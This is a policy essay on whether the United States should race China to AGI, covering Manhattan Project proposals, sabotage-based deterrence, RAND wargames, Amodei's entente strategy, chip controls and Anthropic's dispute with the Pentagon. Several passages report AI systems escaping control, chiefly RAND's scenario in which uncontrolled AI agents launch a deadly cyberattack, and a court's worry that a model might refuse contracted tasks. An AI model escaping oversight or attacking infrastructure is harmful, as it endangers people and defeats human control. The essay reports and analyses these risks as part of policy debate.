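In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

### What the Commission and Aschenbrenner had in mind

The Commission suggested that Congress let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and fund them. It also suggested that the defence secretary give AI equipment and services a "DX rating", the top priority in the system that the US government uses to obtain scarce goods. The newsletter Hyperdimensional explained that the rating would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sold and for other essentials such as electrical transformers, but wouldn't let it seize companies. The rating wouldn't increase the supply of chips, so other buyers would have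 to wait.

In February 2025 two of the commissioners defended the idea in an interview with Axios. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed it to the commission, pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had also relied on contracts with industry. He left the details to the executive branch. Asked about losing control of AGI, he accepted that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. That preference doesn't help if nobody can control AGI. The other commissioner, Randall Schriver, was more worried about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

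In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that once officials understood superintelligence, they would never leave it to a start-up. He expected that the laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily, or work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than be nationalised outright.

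### Evidence about China's aims

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters in 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI". The Commission's report of nearly 800 pages covered technological competition with China in detail but offered little evidence for his claim. The newsletter Hyperdimensional reported finding no mention of AGI outside the recommendation itself, and suggested that someone had inserted the proposal late to see how the public would react. China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but it was mostly about industrial growth, and a country can pursue AI leadership without trying to build AGI first.

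More recent evidence suggests that the Chinese government cares a great deal about spreading AI. In August 2026 the Commission reported that China was systematically collecting data from factories and other businesses that American companies can't gather from the internet, and thought this might give China an advantage in software for commercial and military robots. Kuiken called a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Reuters report.

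The House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) concluded that China was deliberately distributing open-weight models to make other countries depend on them. This doesn't look like a secret rush to build a decisive weapon, because a government building one would have good reason to keep its best models to itself.

The evidence doesn't rule out a secret programme, though. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the Commission found the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, but an army could want them for many purposes short of AGI. China could also start a race because the United States had announced one, and the Commission's recommendation would then help create the threat it was meant to meet.

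### How an AGI programme would differ from the Manhattan Project

The US government had to pay for the atomic bomb because no company would have. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Manhattan Project's cost at 0.4 per cent of US economic output, which matches its most expensive year. The same share of today's economy of roughly $32 trillion a year would be about $130 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 2.3 per cent of the American economy, nearly six times the Manhattan Project's share. The comparison is rough, since some of the money goes to ordinary cloud computing and some to data centres abroad, but American AI is clearly not held back by a lack of money.

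The scientists who built the bomb also had a known physical route. By 1942 they knew that splitting uranium atoms released neutrons that could split more atoms, and they had estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. The main uncertainty was whether factories could make enough of it, which a large budget could help resolve. Mitre and Predd point out that nobody knows an equally clear route from AGI to a wonder weapon. Aschenbrenner could reply that the route to AGI itself is fairly clear, because more computing power and better algorithms have improved AI for years. If so, a crash programme might reach AGI sooner, but the government would still have to find out what weapons AGI could invent.

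An AGI project would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people and hid its purpose from nearly all Americans, although Soviet spies discovered it. An AGI project would need enormous data centres and power stations that satellites can see. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival could monitor its energy use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. The companies that would have to do the work also sell their models to the public, so their competitors can test how good the models are.

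The Manhattan Project had a single product, and the first test explosion in July 1945 proved that it worked, whereas AGI would have thousands of uses. Hyperdimensional compares AGI to electricity and computers, which armies need for factories, supplies and communications, and questions whether a Manhattan Project for electricity would have been sensible. Officials might not know when they had succeeded, because the Commission's definition of AGI is unclear.

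A government programme could still impose much tighter security than companies can, and it could combine their chips. If three companies had equal computing power, a merged project could train a model with three times as much as any of them could alone. But the companies have different technical approaches, and officials would have to choose between them. A state-run race might also suit China better. Hyperdimensional quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who said in 2024 that China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and fill it with a huge number of chips, but had not yet decided to centralise them.

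### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a crash programme in *Superintelligence Strategy* because they expect rivals to sabotage it, and a large data centre would be an easy target. They think this threat could prevent a race. If the United States and China can each wreck the other's attempt to build superintelligence, neither gains by trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A worried state would begin with spying. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for instance by having an insider corrupt a model's training. If that failed, it could openly attack the power supply or cooling systems with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

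They don't expect this arrangement to remain stable on its own. They want governments to make clear which projects would provoke an attack and how an attack might escalate, so that neither side mistakes sabotage of a data centre for the start of a general war. They also want companies to build large data centres far from cities. Inspectors, perhaps using AI to protect commercial secrets, could reassure each side that the other was not close to superintelligence.

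The analogy with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and everyone would know the attack had happened. A state relying on sabotage has to attack first, based on what it thinks its rival will soon be able to do. Chinese leaders who wanted to stop an intelligence explosion would have to decide whether to act when AI led a quarter, half or nearly all of an American company's research, using figures they might not trust. If they waited too long, the explosion might be over before they could respond.

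Sabotage might also achieve too little. A company that loses a data centre still has its researchers and algorithms, and it can continue elsewhere if its chips are spread over many sites. An attack that set a project back by six months would have to be repeated twice a year, each time against a better-prepared target. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A president might tolerate an unexplained power failure at a data centre but could hardly ignore a missile strike in Texas.

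Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. On this view, governments can only choose how orderly the threats will be. This is a good answer to people who propose a crash programme and expect no interference, but it doesn't show that the threats would be credible enough to stop the programme.

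### The Manhattan Trap

The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds these assumptions should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous. They don't try to prove or refute the assumptions themselves.

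If the advantage is decisive, China has as much reason to fear an American project as the United States has to fear a Chinese one. China's nuclear weapons would no longer protect it once the American project succeeded, so China would have to act before then. Its leaders might judge that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, perhaps with conventional missiles, carried less risk than letting the project finish. The United States might retaliate but would want to avoid a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the states that were behind regularly ended up fighting the leader.

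They see three ways a race might avoid this danger. China might not realise how important superintelligence was, but then the United States would have no race with China to win. The United States might hide its progress, but its need for vast data centres makes this unlikely. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Better security could stop China from keeping up by stealing American work, but that would give China more reason to attack.

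The assumption that AGI would be militarily decisive also makes other dangers worse. An AI strong enough to defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the few people who commanded it could overpower their own country's institutions.

Katzke and Futerman describe the race between the United States and China as a "trust dilemma", in which each state would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If China holds back with probability *p*, the United States can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

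That result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If it were worth 8 instead of 2, the United States would need to think the chance of Chinese restraint was above one in three. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better however much the two countries trusted each other, and they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner would probably choose a number above 10, since he expects the winner to gain lasting security and thinks people can keep control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because a state that races alone might still provoke a war, lose control of the AI or lose its democracy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

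Restraint would also require a way to check that the other country was keeping its word. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they think a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are much less optimistic. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example by using special hardware. Events since 2024 support Vaynman and Volpe on this point, because the most capable models have come from companies that sell closely related ones to businesses and the public.

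### Preventive attack

In his chapter for the same collection, Mueller argues that fear of a rival's AI is not enough to cause a war, because leaders must also decide that attacking would improve their position. China might therefore fear an American project without attacking it. The country that reached AGI first might also be the one to attack, to keep its lead over its competitors.

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither Iraq nor Syria could respond with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, even though China had not yet tested a bomb and was far weaker. These cases suggest that a missile attack on an American data centre is less likely than Katzke and Futerman's argument implies. They are much weaker evidence about cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which are cheaper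 and which a government can deny.

Mueller groups the ways a state can discourage an attack on its AI projects into three categories. It can make the projects hard to damage by hiding them, reinforcing them or keeping spare capacity. It can threaten to retaliate. It can also offer its rival something, such as access to the technology or information about its progress, so that leaving the projects alone looks better. All three have drawbacks. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected, including the researchers. A threat of retaliation works poorly if the victim can't prove who was responsible. Offering access would give away some of the lead that the programme was meant to create.

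### Whether a faster race could be safer

Kreps worries more about a long period of uncertainty before AGI than about a fast race. She compares that period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects AGI to help prevent wars by simulating how a crisis might develop, so that leaders could see how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions before imposing either.

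Her argument gives little support to a crash programme, because it requires openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can see test results and how much computing power their rivals are using, and she warns against treating AGI as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. A project modelled on the Manhattan Project would be fast but secret. She also concedes that a country that disclosed its progress could lose out to one that didn't. Shared simulations would help only with misunderstandings. If Chinese leaders correctly concluded that the United States was months away from being able to disarm them, better information would make them more afraid.

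### RAND's exercises

RAND has tried to find out how American officials might react to such news. Its "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours and usually have 10 to 16 participants, who play members of the National Security Council while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, recommend a response to the president, and then receive further news that usually worsens the crisis. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of these simulations.

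*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants often wanted to invest in the laboratories, relax energy regulations or share government data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal procedures, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Both groups wanted the government to be able to judge for itself whether a claim to have built AGI was true.

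*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants who suspected China of the attack wanted to prepare for war in the Taiwan Strait. If rogue AI was responsible, participants wanted China's help to shut down networks. They recognised that the government could hardly do both, so a wrong guess in the first few days might turn an accident into a war. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

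The exercises can't show how likely any of this is, because RAND wrote the scenarios, including the Chinese programme in Two Moonshots. China's hypothetical $200 billion is less than a third of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026. The players represented only the American government, so they never had to deal with Chinese officials who had fears of their own. The results are more useful as evidence about American decision-making. People with the same information recommended opposite policies because they disagreed about whether being first would be decisive.

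### What governments have done

In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which the order describes as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models, and to use them to speed up research in areas such as nuclear energy, new materials and biotechnology. The order didn't make AGI the goal or put the leading AI companies under government direction.

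Companies still control the most advanced models, although Aschenbrenner expected the government to want that control. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it calls for the companies to police themselves. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

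In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on superintelligence and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to use their next meeting, in Shenzhen that November, to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, and Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

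An incident channel could help in a crisis like the one in Robot Insurgency. If American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered the attack, though Chinese leaders would still have to decide whether to believe it. The channel would do much less to ease the fear behind the Manhattan Trap, because Bessent didn't mention any limits on how quickly either country may develop AI, or any inspections to show how close each is to superintelligence.

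## The entente strategy

As an alternative to a crash national programme, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to seek a decisive lead in AI together, while private companies keep building the technology. He called this the "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 and has revised it several times since.

### The plan of October 2024

The coalition would secure the AI supply chain, keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries, and scale up its own AI quickly. Amodei, as quoted by Tegmark, hoped this would bring "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)". The coalition would turn that advantage into military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the rest would become isolated. Eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the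 benefits than to face a stronger opponent.

The United States already restricted chip exports. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* identifies the offer of benefits as new, along with the hope that AI could later defeat censorship inside autocracies and help them become democratic. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. That precedent is mixed because India used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes, to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

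"Entente" is French for "understanding", and historians use it for Britain's 1904 agreement with France. According to Tegmark, RAND used the word for the AI strategy, while others privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". The name is slightly odd for a league of democracies, since the original entente soon included tsarist Russia.

The strategy's last step works only if AI is militarily decisive. China would have to believe that it would lose a confrontation over something it cared about. If China's nuclear weapons still protected it, it could refuse the bargain indefinitely and give up only the benefits.

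### From scaling quickly to slowing down

Amodei has always wanted to use part of the lead for safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed down, and proposed using export controls to build a lead instead. Like Aschenbrenner, he thought a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety, though he admitted the plan might be futile.

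In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that authoritarian countries would keep going and that nobody could enforce an agreement. He was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for preventing biological weapons. He wanted democracies to outclass autocracies militarily, and democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

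In the same essay, he argued that the democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow fully autonomous weapons, but only with great caution, because they might let a handful of people command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Anthropic's *2028* paper, published that May, was more open to talking to China. Anthropic supports dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks it will work best when the United States is far ahead. It argues that in a close race, companies would rush out new models and governments would hesitate to regulate them. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match the abilities of the models American laboratories release in 2028. In the bad one,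 China is only a few months behind, adopts AI faster and sells cheap systems around the world.

In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described the coalition in more detail. Its members would share chips, jointly ensure that they had enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing power, and have to reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he hoped that the whole world would eventually join. This sounds more like a club than like the ultimatum of 2024, although he still wanted the coalition to restrain regimes that remained repressive.

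The largest change came in September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.

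Amodei proposed that every leading company give independent evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He still thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

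However, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still backed chip restrictions and wanted stronger measures against model theft and distillation, so that a slowdown would not let China take the lead.

In late November Amodei added proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The main one would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a "very substantial" delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

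A 90-day standstill would use up a quarter to half of such a lead. The proposed wait would use up less, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, but the delays would add up if every generation had to wait. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would slow China too, since the American models that Chinese companies learn from would be less capable. This would protect the lead only to the extent that Chinese companies depend on those models.

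Amodei still rejects a full stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him as calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But a coalition that limits its own pace can no longer rely on the rapid scaling he proposed in 2024. It has to stay ahead mostly by holding China back, which makes export controls much more important to the strategy.

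### How chip controls are meant to produce the lead

The United States imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States. As Chhabra (2025) implies, talent and ideas also matter but are much harder to control.

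The controls are feasible because few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China can't buy those machines and struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. With fewer chips, Chinese laboratories have to train smaller models and run fewer experiments.

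Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Nvidia would produce 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 50 times as much in 2027. But these figures cover only new chips from one company on each side. They leave out the chips China already has, smuggles or rents abroad, and those Google and Amazon design for themselves. The estimate that the United States would have 11 times as much computing power as China is broader, but it assumes tighter controls. An opinion article in The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one.

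These ratios translate roughly into a lead in years. Suppose computing power grows fourfold a year in both countries and the United States has *r* times as much as China. China would then reach the present American level in log *r* ÷ log 4 years.

| American advantage in computing power | Time for China to reach the present American level |
|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 14 months |
| 11 to 1 | 21 months |
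| 25 to 1 | 28 months |

The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to lock in is therefore plausible if progress depends mainly on computing power. But most estimates put the actual gap in models at four to nine months, well below even the first row. Chinese laboratories must be making up the difference in some other way.

Anthropic mainly blames loopholes. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the controls cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Distillation also gives Chinese companies some of the benefit of American computing power. Better enforcement would lengthen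 the lead if Anthropic is right, but it would help much less if Chinese companies are close behind mainly because their engineers are good.

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, supports both explanations. In written answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) judged that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model on Nvidia H800 chips, which it had probably bought before the United States restricted them in October 2023. Amodei concluded at the time that export controls had become even more important. But a coalition that planned to rely on an 18-month lead for several years would have to worry that a single good model could cut that lead by two-thirds.

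Some Chinese executives agree that the controls hurt. Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who described the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China as "huge, really huge". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the controls a failure because they encourage China to develop its own chips. He would like to sell more chips there, but his concern is reasonable. Anthropic replies that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls.

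The disagreement is largely about timing. Amodei thinks China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will probably arrive within those years. If powerful AI took 15 years to arrive, the controls might give China the time and the motive to build an independent chip industry.

### Other company leaders and American allies

Sam Altman proposed a similar coalition in the *Washington Post* in July 2024, three months before Amodei's essay. He presented the future as a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. He wanted an American-led group of countries to invest in security, data centres and power, and to agree on export rules. He emphasized military superiority much less than Amodei did.

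Alexandr Wang has been more combative. In January 2025, Scale AI, which he then ran, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war". Two months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage. The two views are consistent if winning means staying strong and competitive, but the warning would apply to a coalition that wanted its rivals to give up competing.

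Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call to slow down, and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected the call, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Google then released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so the leaders' support had not ended the competition between their companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules aimed at the leading laboratories would let them shut out newcomers, and that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce the rules.

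America's allies may not follow as readily as the strategy requires. They have bargaining power because the coalition can't control the chip supply without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Chip restrictions also cost their companies sales in China. In return, Amodei promises them access to the technology, but the American government can withdraw that access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

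The Korea Times article suggests that middle powers pool their resources to gain more influence over AI. They would start far behind, since the article puts the European Union's share of computing capacity at only about 5 per cent. Many allies may therefore go along with American policy because they depend on American AI, even if they doubt they will get a fair share of the benefits.

### How China might respond

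The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to protect Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from the governance of AI. The newspaper has reasons to attack an American plan, but its description isn't absurd, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate on a slowdown while trying to deny it the chips it would need to catch up.

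In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade in order to secure a deal that binds both countries. This would make export controls a bargaining tool, whereas the entente strategy treats them as the source of the coalition's lead. The coalition would risk losing that lead if it offered to lift the controls, but China would have little reason to agree to anything if they were never lifted.

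Critics also fear that openly seeking superiority will speed up the race. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that democracies need enough military power to defend themselves. But he asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He also finds the claim that a better model would lead to military domination more asserted than demonstrated.

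Amodei answers that China will race whatever Americans do, because the technology is so valuable. Anthropic points out that the Chinese military already plans around AI and uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. This is a good reply to the claim that American restraint alone would end the competition, but a weaker one to the fear of preventive sabotage or war, because a government that competes calmly with a slightly stronger rival may still panic about one that intends to contain it. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

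The wording of the proposal may matter too. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, argued that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and that governments might agree more easily on what they all stand to lose. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its new dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying that both sides follow them. Anthropic would prefer to negotiate from a large lead, but work on verification could start now, whatever the size of the lead.

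### Who benefits and who would be armed

Anthropic stands to gain from much of what Amodei recommends. Export controls and action against distillation would weaken its cheapest competitors, and a slowdown would come while Anthropic was ahead. David Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) why anyone should trust the company winning the race to set the speed of the race. Anthropic was then preparing to go public, which it did in November. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, noted that the shares rose about 8 per cent when Amodei announced his delay, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much.

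The policy does cost Anthropic some revenue. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and it has since lost military business over its principles. Amodei also lists AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to seize power. Still, his financial interest is a good reason to want independent estimates of the lead and the chip gap, though it doesn't make him wrong.

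Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, raised a more basic objection about the governments that would receive the weapons. It mocked Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and criticized him for arming an American government that had just invaded one sovereign country and was, in its words, "trying to starve another into submission".

Amodei accepts that safeguards are eroding in some democracies. He compares their AI-equipped armed forces to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. His coalition would require members to respect civil liberties, but that rule would be hardest to enforce against the United States. The other members could hardly expel it, because the coalition would have no lead without American companies and chips.

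### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how the American government could use Claude. Its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, barred using the model for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and refused to let a private supplier decide how the armed forces operate.

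Negotiations failed. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, and that the designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

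The first case went to Judge Rita Lin in California, who suspended the designation in March and ruled against the government in August. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she found the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also rejected the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to models inside military systems. The government didn't seem to fear sabotage, since Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology days before he called the company a risk. In March the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

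In the second case, however, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and allowed by contract. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling didn't cover the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including further review.

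Each side had a serious argument. A commander needs to know that software will work in a war, and voters never chose Anthropic to decide how the United States fights. But the Pentagon's promise to obey the law gives little protection where the law doesn't yet account for AI. Under current law, for instance, the government can buy bulk data about Americans from private companies, and AI makes that data far more revealing.

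The dispute shows how little a company can demand from a state with other suppliers. Anthropic could refuse to remove its limits, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from using another company's model, and the military already had Google's Gemini. If every leading company had insisted on the same terms, the Pentagon would have had to accept those terms, do without the best AI, or use its legal powers to force a company to comply.

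In June Amodei asked for legislation on the same subjects. He wants to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, stop the government from buying bulk data for surveillance, and require autonomous weapons to obey courts and legislatures, perhaps through an "off switch" held by judges. Unlike a clause in Anthropic's contract, such laws would apply to the Pentagon whichever company supplied its AI.
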